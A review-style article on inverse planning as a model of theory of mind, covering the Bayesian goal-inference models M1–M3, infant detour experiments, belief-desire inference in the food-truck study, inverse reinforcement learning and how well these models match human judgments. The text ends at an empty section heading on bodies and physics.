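# Inverse planning in theory of mind, and whether predicting agents requires a planner

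## Theory of mind, planning and the question

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs and other mental states to agents, and to use them to explain and predict what the agents do. People do this all day, mostly without noticing. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman walking down a street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have dropped a letter in a mailbox and be rushing to her next errand, or she may have changed her mind about where to go. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe), an earlier paper, uses the same example and adds that she may have remembered something she left behind or seen someone she wants to avoid.

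Each of these explanations combines something the woman wants with something she believes. If she left her wallet in a café, she wants it back and believes it is still there. A passer-by could then predict that she will run to the café, go in, and probably come out walking. If she is avoiding someone, she is more likely to turn down a side street and stay away for a while. Her movements so far are identical in the two cases, so to predict what she will do next, the passer-by has to form some view of why she turned.

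In this example the woman is the actor, the agent whose behaviour someone watches. The passer-by is the observer, the person or system that explains or predicts the actor's behaviour.

### Planning

To act on her desire for the wallet, the woman has to work out which actions will get it back, such as going to the café. A planner is a process that takes a goal, a situation and a model of what actions do, and computes which actions serve the goal by comparing their consequences. One action is usually not enough, so the planner has to find a sequence.

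Computer scientists and economists describe such problems as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. An MDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, how each action affects the state, and the resulting costs or rewards. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues built for their 2009 experiments, the state consists of the positions of the obstacles, the possible goals and the actor. The actor can stay put or move one square in any of eight compass directions, and a move succeeds unless an obstacle blocks it. A step north, south, east or west costs one unit, and a diagonal step costs about 1.41, the length of the diagonal. Standing still also costs one unit, so the actor gains nothing by waiting. The costs stop once the actor reaches the goal.

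Suppose an agent's goal is four squares to the east. With nothing in the way, the shortest route is four steps east, with a length of 4. If an obstacle is on the middle square, the shortest route is a diagonal step up, two steps east and a diagonal step down, with a length of about 4.83. If someone then removes the obstacle, the detour is about 0.83 longer than the direct route, so a planner will go straight instead.

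Golf fits the same format, except that the effects of actions are uncertain. The state includes the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, and each shot adds one to the score. Since nobody knows exactly where a difficult shot will land, a good player minimises the expected score. Baker and colleagues also describe a restaurant kitchen where a head chef sends a line cook for two raw eggs, and someone who sees only the eggs cannot tell whether the chef is working towards a frittata or a soufflé.

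In the kitchen, the chef starts with a goal and chooses actions to reach it, but the observer has to work out the goal from the actions. Baker and colleagues call the observer's task inverse planning, which means inferring an actor's goals or beliefs by asking which of them would lead a planner to produce the observed actions.

### The intentional stance

Inverse planning assumes that actors tend to choose sensible means to their ends. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made this assumption central to his account of everyday prediction well before anyone tested the maze models. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares prediction from this assumption with two other ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone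 who takes the design stance skips the physics and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring.

The intentional stance treats the thing being predicted as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and expects it to act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett's rule is to credit the agent with all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. The predictor starts by assuming ideal rationality and revises downward as circumstances require. Dennett holds that people use this strategy all the time, and that it also works on most mammals and on chess-playing computers.

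The last step takes the most work. Dennett writes that "a little practical reasoning" from the chosen beliefs and desires will often yield what the agent ought to do, and that the observer should predict the agent will do it. Working out what an agent ought to do, given its goals, is what a planner does, so read literally, the intentional stance has the observer do some planning on the actor's behalf. But Dennett describes a strategy and argues that it works, which leaves open what process in the observer's head carries it out.

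### The teleological stance and the detour experiments

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra argue that infants begin with something simpler, the teleological stance. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) defines this as relating an action to a goal state and to the constraints of the situation, assuming that actions bring about goals by the most efficient means available, which is the principle of rational action. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) gives a stricter version, in which a goal explains an action if and only if the observer sees the action as the most justifiable one towards that goal within the constraints of reality.

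None of this requires the observer to think about minds. Csibra and Gergely illustrate the point with the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by a future state of the world, while "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a desire inside the chicken. The simpler explanation works as long as the actor has the facts right. It fails for a man who searches a drawer for keys that someone has moved, because searching there is not an efficient way to get them. An observer can still make sense of his search by assuming he has a false belief and asking what would be efficient if that belief were true. Csibra and Gergely suggest that children develop full theory of mind in this way, keeping the principle of rational action and adding imagined states of the world to the real ones. They also suggest that older observers keep using the simpler teleological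 stance whenever beliefs match the facts.

The evidence for the principle in infants began with *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995). *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021), a review and meta-analysis of this work, describes the animation. A small ball moves towards a large one, stops at a rectangle between them, and goes back. It then sets off again, jumps over the rectangle and carries on until it touches the large ball. Twelve-month-olds watched this repeatedly so that their interest would fall. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed two new films, one in which the small ball made the same jump over empty space and one in which it went straight to the large ball.

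The infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path, as if the jump surprised them, even though infants usually look longer at what is new. A control group had first seen the same jump with the rectangle standing behind the small ball, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked about equally at the two test films. The researchers concluded that the infants in the main group had identified the ball's goal and expected the ball to take the best route now open.

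The 1995 paper credited infants with the intentional stance. Wik recounts that, after criticism, Gergely and Csibra accepted that a reading without mental states explained the results equally well. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same looking pattern at nine months and describes an experiment in which infants never saw the actor reach its goal. A large ball followed a small one, which slipped through a gap between two barriers. The gap was too narrow for the large ball, so it had to go around. When the experimenters widened the gap, twelve-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. They had apparently worked out that it was trying to catch the small one.

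These results do not yet show that infants compare how much effort actions take. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, Liu and Spelke (2017) list simpler explanations of the earlier detour findings. Infants might know that agents move in straight lines when nothing blocks them, expect an agent that has been efficient to stay efficient, or learn that the agent jumps just high enough to clear the barrier. To test these possibilities, Liu and Spelke showed six-month-olds an agent leaping over barriers of various heights, and then either making a low jump over a much lower barrier or repeating a high one. Neither path was straight, so expecting straight lines would not favour either jump, but infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds on average and at the low jump for 11.4. In another experiment, the agent had previously jumped high with nothing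 in its way, so infants could not have learned from its past behaviour that it was efficient or how its jumps matched the barriers. They still expected the jump that took less effort once a barrier appeared.

*Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of 1,899 infants, covering expectations about objects as well as agents. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events, a small effect (0.29 standard deviations) that a preference for visual novelty did not fully explain. One statistical check suggested publication bias, but another did not. Wik, who studied only expectations of efficient action, found a somewhat larger effect of 0.43 across 36 experimental conditions and almost none across 17 control conditions, again with signs of publication bias. The detour result continues to appear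 in new samples. In a control experiment for *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer at a needless detour, with strong statistical support.

Related evidence has held up less well. Csibra cites an experiment in which 14-month-olds copied a woman who switched on a light with her forehead, but mostly did not copy her if a blanket had kept her hands busy. This looks like reasoning about efficient means. However, *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) reports the opposite pattern after changing how eye-catching the surroundings were, and attributes it to distraction.

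So infants probably do expect efficient action, although the effect is modest. They do not need a full planner to show this expectation in these experiments, because the films present two finished paths. An infant can prefer the more efficient one just by judging the two, which is easier than finding the most efficient path among all those available.

### Does a good predictor need a planner?

If actors plan and observers expect them to plan well, it seems natural that a good observer must contain a planner too. The question of whether it must has three versions, and evidence that settles one can leave the others open.

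One question is whether good prediction needs a planner. An observer might instead use a script, a stored routine or rule that gives an actor's next action without deriving it from a goal. Someone whose neighbour catches the 8.15 train every weekday can predict tomorrow's departure without considering where the neighbour is going. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe object that predictors of this kind do well only while the environment stays the same. If the station closes, an observer who has only a record of past mornings cannot tell that the neighbour will take the bus, but one who knows the neighbour's destination can work it out. It is unclear how far this objection applies, because a large enough record of past behaviour may include what other people did when their stations closed.

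Another version of the question is whether the observer needs to use its own planner to predict others. One proposal is that people do this with a shared planner, the same one they use to make their own decisions. This is a case of what philosophers call simulation theory, the broader view that people predict others by running their own mental processes. The alternative is a dedicated planner, which models other agents and is separate from the one the observer acts with. Baker and colleagues propose that "the same kinds of cognitive machinery" that support goal-directed action can also run in an inverse direction. That wording could describe one mechanism with two uses or two mechanisms of similar design. A shared planner and a dedicated planner would make the same predictions if they had the same model of the actor, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

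Studies of very young infants give mixed evidence on this point, and the effects at this age are weak and inconsistent. Wik describes a training study in which infants of about three and a half months, too young to grasp objects, wore Velcro gloves that let them pick up a ball. Only the infants with this experience later expected another person to reach efficiently, which suggests that acting and predicting draw on something in common. In a later study, however, untrained infants of about the same age looked longer at an inefficient reach than at an efficient one when the person's touch changed the state of an object. They showed no strong preference when the person only grasped the object and moved it.

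The remaining version of the question is whether an approximation that takes less computation does as well as a planner. An observer could guess that an actor is heading for whatever object it is moving towards, which takes almost no computation and is often right. A network trained on many examples could go further and give the planner's answer in one quick step, without comparing any consequences when it answers. Whether these shortcuts do as well as a planner depends on the test. One that matches a planner in familiar mazes may fail in a maze with an unusual wall, and an average over many easy cases can hide that failure.

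Whether predicting agents requires a planner depends on whether the question is about what the observer contains, whether it uses its own planner, or how it was trained. An observer can predict others with a dedicated planner, separate from any it uses to choose its own actions. A network trained on a planner's output may need no planner when it predicts, even though its makers needed one to train it.

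For psychology, the answer bears on how people read minds. If people predict others with the same planner they use for their own actions, their own preferences and knowledge should bias their predictions, and people who plan poorly should also predict others poorly. If they rely on stored regularities, their accuracy should depend on how much they have seen of people like the actor.

The answer also matters for machines. If only a planner can predict people well across changing circumstances, then any system that learns to do so will contain a planner, even if its engineers trained it only to predict. In principle, that planner could work out how to reach goals other than those of the person it models. If approximations are good enough, an accurate predictor may not contain a planner, and its engineers should then look for errors in situations unlike the ones it learned from.

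## How an inverse-planning model works

Whether an observer can do without a planner depends on what the planner contributes to a prediction. In the model that Baker and colleagues published in 2009, planning is used in only one step, which works out the actions to expect for each goal the actor might have. The remaining steps use probability. They compare the expected actions with what the actor did to infer which goals are likely, then use those goals to predict the next action.

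### The cost of reaching a goal

The mazes in the main experiments are grids 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals, A, B and C. A wall rises from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it has a gap the actor can pass through. Each maze is an MDP with the same cost per step as before.

The planner computes two quantities for every goal g. V(s, g) is the total cost that the actor should expect to pay on the way from square s to the goal. Q(s, a, g) is the cost to expect if the actor takes action a first and then carries on to the goal:

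Q(s, a, g) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, g)

C(s, a) is the cost of the action, s′ is a square where the actor might land, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing there. The Σ sums over all such squares. Moves in these mazes always succeed, so the sum has one term, and Q is the cost of the next step plus the cost of the rest of the journey.

V and Q depend on each other, so the planner starts with a guess and improves it, a method known as value iteration. In the simplest form, the planner sets the goal square's cost to zero and every other square's cost to that of its lowest-cost action, given the current guesses for its neighbours. It repeats this across the grid until the numbers stop changing. Squares next to the goal settle first, and correct costs then spread outwards along the routes around the walls.

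### From costs to actions

A perfect planner would always take the cheapest action. An observer who expected this would be stuck after a single wasted step, because no goal could explain it. The model therefore uses a softmax choice rule, which makes cheaper actions more probable without making them certain:

P(a | s, g) = exp(−β × Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β × Q(s, a′, g))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in square s, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the actor chooses the best action. With only two actions, the probabilities depend only on β and the difference between the actions' costs. If one action has a cost one unit lower, the actor takes it with probability 0.73 when β is 1, 0.88 when β is 2 and 0.993 when β is 5. When β is 0, the actor chooses at random.

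Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, give the full mathematics and build this unreliability into the planning itself. They define V(s, g) as the average of Q over the actions that the softmax rule would produce:

V(s, g) = Σ P(a | s, g) × Q(s, a, g)

The expected length of a journey then allows for the mistakes the actor will probably make, so it is greater than the length of the shortest path. The difference grows as β falls.

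### From actions to goals, and back to actions

The softmax rule gives the probability of an action if the actor has a certain goal. The observer needs the reverse, the probability of a goal given the actions, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the goal before the actor has done anything. The term before it is the likelihood, which for a whole path is the product of the softmax probabilities of its steps. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for each goal and divides each result by the sum of the results.

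To predict what the actor will do next, the observer averages over the goals that are still possible:

P(next action | actions, environment) = Σ P(next action | goal, environment) × P(goal | actions, environment)

Because the formula sums over goals, an observer can predict an action without settling on one explanation. If two goals are equally likely and either would lead the agent to step north, the observer can confidently predict that step without knowing which goal the agent has.

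### A junction, worked through

Suppose an actor reaches a wall with a gap and can go through the gap or around the wall. The observer thinks that goals A and B are equally likely. The route to B has length 4 through the gap and 8 around the wall, while the route to A has length 9 through the gap and 7 around the wall. To keep the arithmetic short, each route counts as a single action whose cost is its length.

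The actor goes around. If it wants A, this route's utility is 2 units higher than the other's, so with β = 1 the probability of going around is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. If it wants B, the utility of going around is 4 units lower, and the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(4)), or about 0.018. Since the priors are equal, the probability that the actor wants A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.018), or about 0.98.

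| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost through the gap | 9 | 4 |
| Cost around the wall | 7 | 8 |
| Probability of going around (β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.018 |
| Probability of the goal once the actor has gone around (β = 1) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Probability of going around (β = 0.25) | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Probability of the goal once the actor has gone around (β = 0.25) | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Most of the evidence about the actor's goal comes from the route the actor did not take. An actor heading for B would have gone straight through the gap, so taking the long way around suggests the other goal. Baker and colleagues call this kind of reasoning counterfactual. In a maze with no gap, the actor would have to take the long way around to reach either goal, and the same movement would give no evidence of which one the actor wanted.

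If the same actor returns to the same junction, the observer should expect it to go around with probability 0.98 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.018, or about 0.86, up from 0.45 before the first trip.

These conclusions depend on β and on the prior. With β = 0.25, an actor heading for B would mistakenly go around the wall more than a quarter of the time, so the probability of A rises only to 0.70 after one trip and to about 0.84 after a second. With β back at 1, an observer who initially gave A a probability of 0.1 would reach about 0.84 after one trip.

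Suppose someone knocks out another piece of wall just beyond the gap, which cuts the cost of reaching A that way from 9 to 5. The observer still believes that the actor wants A, but the lowest-cost route now leads through the gap, so the predicted probability of going around drops from 0.86 to about 0.12. The observer can make this prediction without ever having seen the actor use the gap. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker and colleagues write the prediction formula with separate symbols for the old and new environments to allow for such changes.

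### Where the planner comes in

Given the four costs, 4, 8, 9 and 7, the rest of the example is simple arithmetic. The model gets these costs from a planner, which finds the best way from the junction to each goal along each route. When the wall changed, the 9 became a 5 because the planner ran again on the new maze.

*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same equations for a treasure-hunt game in which one player can pay to watch another. Its softmax rule uses the estimated cost of the best plan after each action, and it simulates what the other player will do with A*, a standard search algorithm. A* builds up possible routes by always extending the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost to go. Value iteration and A* work quite differently, but either can supply the costs, and Bayes' rule is applied the same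 way in both cases.

The planner also has to run once for every goal the observer is considering, in every new environment, whereas an actor needs a plan only for its own goal. This is one reason Baker and colleagues consider inverse planning considerably harder than planning. The extra work is trivial in a small maze with three goals, but a passer-by watching a stranger in a city could think of hundreds of possible goals. An observer might save work by planning roughly, or by recalling results from memory, without changing the remaining steps.

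### Changing goals and subgoals

The model so far, which Baker and colleagues call M1, assumes that the actor has one goal and keeps it until reaching it. M1 can explain a change of direction only as noise, so it implies that the woman who turns and runs the other way pursues her goals erratically, with a low β. Two extensions allow more natural explanations.

In M2 the actor's goal can change. After each action the actor keeps its goal with probability 1 − γ (gamma) and otherwise switches to one of the others, each equally likely. The observer updates the probabilities at every step:

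P(goal now | path so far) ∝ P(latest step | goal now) × Σ P(goal now | previous goal) × P(previous goal | path before the latest step)

At the junction, with the original costs and β = 1, the actor has gone around the wall and the probability that its goal is A is 0.98. The routes to A and B split beyond the wall, and turning away from the goal costs 4 units more than turning towards it. The actor turns towards B. In M1, this turn nearly cancels the evidence from the earlier detour, leaving A at 0.47 and B at 0.53. In M2 with γ = 0.25, the observer allows for a change of mind before the turn, which lowers A from 0.98 to 0.74, and the turn then raises B to 0.95.

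The observer can also use M2 to infer an earlier goal, such as what the actor wanted when it first reached the junction. To do this, the observer combines evidence from the path up to that moment with evidence from what came after. In the example, the probability that the actor wanted A at the junction is about 0.94, although its current goal is almost certainly B. The actor probably set out for A and then changed its mind. M1 allows only one goal per path, so it gives the same probabilities for both moments.

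The value of γ therefore controls how quickly old evidence loses its weight. At 0, M2 is the same as M1. If γ is so high that the actor effectively draws a new goal at random after every step, only the latest move counts, and the observer guesses that the actor is heading for whatever it last moved towards. Baker and colleagues call this extreme case H and use it as a simple rival to inverse planning. Their version still relies on the planner, whose costs determine what counts as moving towards a goal.

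M3 lets the actor have a subgoal, a square it wants to pass through on the way to its final goal. The woman, for example, may have wanted to post her letter first. (The 2007 paper numbers these two models the other way round.) The parameter κ (kappa) is the prior probability that the actor has a subgoal, and the model divides it equally among the possible subgoal squares.

This division keeps the observer from inferring a subgoal from every small deviation. In a maze with 150 squares and κ = 0.5, before the actor moves, having no subgoal is 150 times as probable as having a subgoal on one particular square. Suppose the actor takes a detour of 4 extra units through that square, and that an actor with this subgoal would do so with probability 0.98. Without a subgoal, the probability is 0.018 when β is 1. The detour is therefore about 55 times as likely with the subgoal as without it, but having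 no subgoal is still nearly three times as probable as having this one. If the actor then starts from somewhere else and takes a similar detour through the same square, having the subgoal becomes about 20 times as probable as having none.

An earlier version of M3 may explain why the control group in the infant detour experiment showed no clear preference. When Baker and colleagues simulated a similar animation, the best explanation of a jump over nothing was that the ball's goal was to pass through a point on the curve. An observer who draws that conclusion has little reason to expect a straight path later.

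M2 and M3 can both explain an indirect path. Under M2 the actor changed its mind and may do so again, while under M3 it had a subgoal and should go through the same place next time. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose between the two by applying Bayes' rule at a higher level, to infer which kind of goal best explains everything they have seen in a given setting.

### Uncertain beliefs

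An MDP assumes that the actor knows everything about its situation. It can't explain why a man searches a drawer for keys that someone has moved, and would have to treat his search as noise. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) replace the MDP with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the actor sees only part of the world and plans based on its beliefs, which are probabilities for the different ways the world might be.

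Their main example is a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots and three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican). At most two of the trucks can come on any day. From his office the student sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he turns back and eats at the Korean truck. People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck would be there, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

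For a single action, the observer's calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | old belief, percept) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The rightmost factor is the observer's prior over what the student believes, what he likes and where the trucks are. The next factor gives what he can see, which is anything in his line of sight. Another gives the belief he should hold after seeing it, again by Bayes' rule. The leftmost factor applies the softmax rule to the actions of a planner that uses this belief.

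A strong desire or a confident belief can explain the same action. Suppose the student values a Korean lunch at 6, a Mexican lunch at 10 and a Lebanese one at almost nothing. Walking from the Korean truck to check the far spot and eat there subtracts 2 from the value of his lunch, and walking back to eat Korean food subtracts another 2. If he eats Korean food straight away, he gets 6. If he goes to look, he gets 8 when the Mexican truck is there and 2 when it is not. Looking is worthwhile only if he gives the Mexican truck a probability above two thirds. If he values Mexican food at 20, a probability above one quarter is enough. An observer who sees him walk can therefore infer that he likes Mexican food a great deal or was fairly sure of finding it, and has to consider both at once.

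The same formula lets an observer learn about the world by watching someone who can see more of it. When the observer cannot see the far spot, and the student goes to look and does not come back, a truck he prefers to the Korean one is probably parked there.

This flexibility means planning requires much more computation. A maze has a limited number of squares, but an agent can have infinitely many belief states, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Baker and colleagues noted in 2009 that optimal planning in POMDPs is computationally intractable, and that any working version would need an approximation.

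### Rewards against costs

In M1 to M3 the actor's goal is simply given. The models do not ask why the actor chose it or whether it was worth the trouble. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from early childhood, expect others to weigh rewards against costs. A plan π (pi) has a utility, which is the sum of the rewards R that the actor collects in the states it passes through, minus the costs C of its actions:

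U(π) = Σ [R(s) − C(π(s))]

Here π(s) is the action that the plan prescribes in state s. The actor chooses a plan by a softmax rule, with a probability proportional to exp(β × U(π)). Jara-Ettinger and colleagues divide the utility by a noise parameter instead of multiplying it by β, which comes to the same thing. The observer then infers costs and rewards together:

P(C, R | actions) ∝ P(actions | C, R) × P(C, R)

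P(actions | C, R) = Σ P(actions | π) × P(π | C, R)

The sum in the second line runs over all the plans the actor might have followed, so here too the observer has to know which plans are available and how good each one is.

If a puppet picks crackers over cookies when both are equally far away, but picks cookies when they are closer, only the first choice shows which it prefers. The puppet could still prefer crackers in the second case. If crackers are worth 5 to it and cookies 4, and the extra distance to the crackers subtracts 2, cookies are the better choice. An observer who only counted choices would conclude that the puppet likes the two equally, but five-year-olds infer that it prefers crackers. They can also use a puppet's known preferences to infer how hard an action is for it. When two puppets both take cookies from a low box and leave crackers on a high one, children judge that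 the puppet who prefers crackers is the one who cannot climb.

The model also implies that some choices reveal more than others. Someone who climbs to the top shelf for an orange must want it quite badly, while someone who takes an orange within reach may hardly care. A refusal reveals more when the action would have been easy. Turning down something that would take no effort shows a lack of interest, but someone who turns down a favour that takes a lot of effort may still want to help. In M1 to M3, by contrast, staying put only wastes the actor's time.

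Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call the calculus naive because it describes how people think others make decisions. They accept that real decisions often depart from it, as economists have shown. So the planner an observer uses could be a poor model of how actors really choose.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

A closely related problem arose in reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act from the rewards it receives. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) study the reverse task of finding a reward function that explains behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal. They wanted to use this to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what an animal or other natural system is optimising.

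The central difficulty is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell address this by looking for a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

Softmax models rule out some of these solutions, since an actor with nothing to gain would move at random, but they are still ambiguous. In the junction example, doubling all four costs and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so an observer can't tell from the actor's choices whether it has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weaker preferences and chooses more carefully. The naive utility calculus has a related ambiguity, because a person who takes a long walk may be putting up with the walk to get somewhere or may enjoy walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume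 that people treat actions as costly and outcomes as rewarding unless that fails to explain what they see.

The Bayesian models use priors to handle this ambiguity. In M1, the observer considers a handful of goals and treats the cost of movement as known, which leaves far fewer possibilities than the set of all reward functions. Baker and colleagues argue that this is also closer to how people think, since the goals people attribute to others usually concern particular objects or other agents.

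*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, by Jara-Ettinger, brings the two lines of work together. It proposes that an observer predicts someone's actions by running a reinforcement-learning model with that person's supposed beliefs and desires, and infers those beliefs and desires by inverting the model. This account is broader than inverse planning because reinforcement learning includes both model-based methods, which plan using a model of what actions do, and model-free methods, which learn from experience how good each action tends to be and store the result. Baker and colleagues built their account on the model-based kind. An observer with a model-free version could store the values 4, 8, 9 and 7 and predict just as well at the familiar junction, but would keep using the 9 after someone had opened the wall.

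## How well inverse planning matches human judgments

An inverse-planning model assigns a probability to every goal at every step. To compare these probabilities with human judgments, researchers usually show people a scene, ask them to rate the possible explanations, and correlate their average ratings with the model's probabilities. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Inverse-planning models often score above 0.9, but these scores need to be compared with those of rival models, because a much simpler rule sometimes scores almost as high.

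### Goals in mazes

In 2009 Baker and colleagues tested M1, M2 and M3 in three experiments. In Experiment 1, 16 people watched a dot move through the mazes. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal, and that it could go through gaps in walls but not through the walls themselves. The animation paused partway, and participants picked the most likely of the three goals and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale. The researchers made 99 stimuli by varying the position of goal C, the wall and the path.

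The competing model, H, assumed that the actor is heading for whatever it last moved towards. Models with more parameters can fit a wider range of data, so the researchers used cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts answers that were not used to fit it.

| Correlation with people's judgments | M1 (one fixed goal) | M2 (goal can change) | M3 (possible subgoal) | H (latest move only) |
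|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Experiment 2: goal at an earlier moment | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 3: future path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

M2 matched people's judgments best in Experiment 1, but H came very close and did better than M1 and M3. On most trials the actor took a short path to one goal, and all four models gave similar answers. Their answers differed in mazes with a gap in the wall. In some of these, the actor went around the wall and then took steps that led equally well to A or B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an actor who wanted B would have gone through the gap. H had discarded that evidence and rated the two about equally. If the actor then turned towards B, people switched to B straight away. M2 and H predicted the switch, while M1 still rated A as more likely.

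So people do use the earlier path, but they drop what it suggested when a recent move contradicts it. The difference between 0.96 and 0.97 looks trivial because so few trials could reveal this use of the path. H leaves out memory of the path but still relies on the planner's costs, so its high score does not mean that people can manage without a planner.

In Experiment 2, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path, with a red cross marking an earlier point, and rated which goal the alien had in mind at that point. M1 and M3 allow only one final goal per path, so they predicted the same answer wherever the cross was. People's answers changed along the path, as M2 and H predicted. But to fit these answers, M2's probability of changing goals had to rise from 0.25 per step in Experiment 1 to 0.65, and its β had to fall from 2 to 0.5. Baker and colleagues suggest that the task was harder,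 and that people expected erratic behaviour because the instructions said scientists were unsure how the aliens chose where to go. That may be right, but M2 still described people well only after the researchers adjusted its assumptions about the actor.

In Experiment 3, 23 participants watched an alien travel to a single visible goal, then predicted whether it would take a direct route from a new starting point or one that passed through a possible subgoal. They saw up to four journeys and made a new prediction after each. When the alien kept detouring through the same square, people increasingly expected the indirect route, especially if the detours were long. They did not expect it when a wall explained the bend in the path, or when the paths shared no midpoint.

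M3 matched these predictions closely. M1 always predicted the direct route. M2 and H had no natural way to carry a goal over from one journey to the next. Even when extended to do so, they interpreted each detour as a change of goal and predicted more of the same wandering.

M2 best matched people's judgments in Experiments 1 and 2, and M3 did in Experiment 3. A good match is less convincing when there are several models to choose from, so Baker and colleagues also calculated how probable the animations in each experiment were under each model, which does not depend on participants' answers. In each experiment, the model that best matched people was also the most probable one. This supports their suggestion that people infer what kind of goal an agent has, although three experiments are not many.

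### Beliefs and desires together

In the mazes the actor could see everything, so participants never had to think about its beliefs. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) proposed a way to model inferences about beliefs and desires together. The 2017 food-truck study tested such a model against several rivals. Participants watched the student walk around the campus, then rated on seven-point scales how much he liked each truck and what he had originally believed was in the far spot. When he turned back to the Korean truck, the model gave the same answers as the 16 people who rated that walk.

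In the study's other experiment, participants made judgments about the world instead. They watched someone look for food carts and rated how likely each of six possible arrangements of the carts was. Baker and colleagues report that the full model closely matched people's ratings in both experiments. They built three simpler models to find out which parts of the full model mattered.

TrueBelief uses an MDP, in which the actor already knows where everything is, so the model has to treat the student's walk to the far spot as a mistake.

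NoCost keeps the beliefs but removes the cost of walking. In the earlier example, that cost meant the student went to look only if he was fairly sure of finding the Mexican truck. Without it, he should look even if he thinks the truck is very unlikely to be there, because he can always come back. An observer can then infer almost nothing from his walk about how confident he was.

MotionHeuristic challenges inverse planning more than H does in one respect, because it does not plan at all. It turns the actor's movements directly into ratings, on the principle that people want what they move towards. The researchers fitted its weights to the participants' answers, with 10 for ratings of beliefs and desires and 48 for ratings of cart arrangements. Even so, such a rule struggles with the student who turns back. He never moves towards a Mexican truck, because there isn't one, and he ends up walking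 to the Korean truck. Baker and colleagues conclude that even these basic inferences need a model of how beliefs and desires produce actions.

### Groups of hunters

With several actors, an observer also has to work out who is cooperating with whom. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied this in *Theory of Minds* (2019) with a grid game in which three hunters chase two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for one point. A stag is worth 20 points, but it runs from nearby hunters, and at least two must enter its square at the same moment to catch it. Those hunters split the points. The game ends with the first catch.

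In their model, a hunter acting alone chooses the best response to what it expects the others to do, while hunters on a team act as if a single planner controlled them all to maximize the total score. The observer works out what each hunter would do under each possible set of teams, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the teams from the hunters' moves.

Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes and rated, at three moments in each, how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model's probabilities correlated with the average ratings at 0.90. A single move was often enough for both people and the model to identify a team, and both the ratings and the model's probabilities changed when a hunter who had seemed to be helping with a stag went for a hare. The model's probabilities were generally more extreme than people's ratings. In one scene, people judged two hunters to be a team sooner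 than the model did, though the model could match them if it was given a higher prior probability of cooperation.

The same participants also predicted each hunter's next move, and the model's correlation with these predictions was lower, at 0.74. The alternative was a level-K model, a standard tool in behavioural game theory, in which each hunter plans a best response to slightly less sophisticated opponents. It reached only 0.38 because it cannot represent hunters planning as a team.

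That is strong evidence that people think about teams, but it does not distinguish planning from simpler strategies, because level-K hunters also plan. An observer could also have guessed that two hunters were cooperating by seeing them close in on the same stag. Shum and colleagues chose varied layouts to make such shortcuts less likely to work, but they acknowledge that cooperation in their scenes always meant converging on a place. They propose using doors and buttons so that agents can cooperate without converging.

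### Bodies and physics

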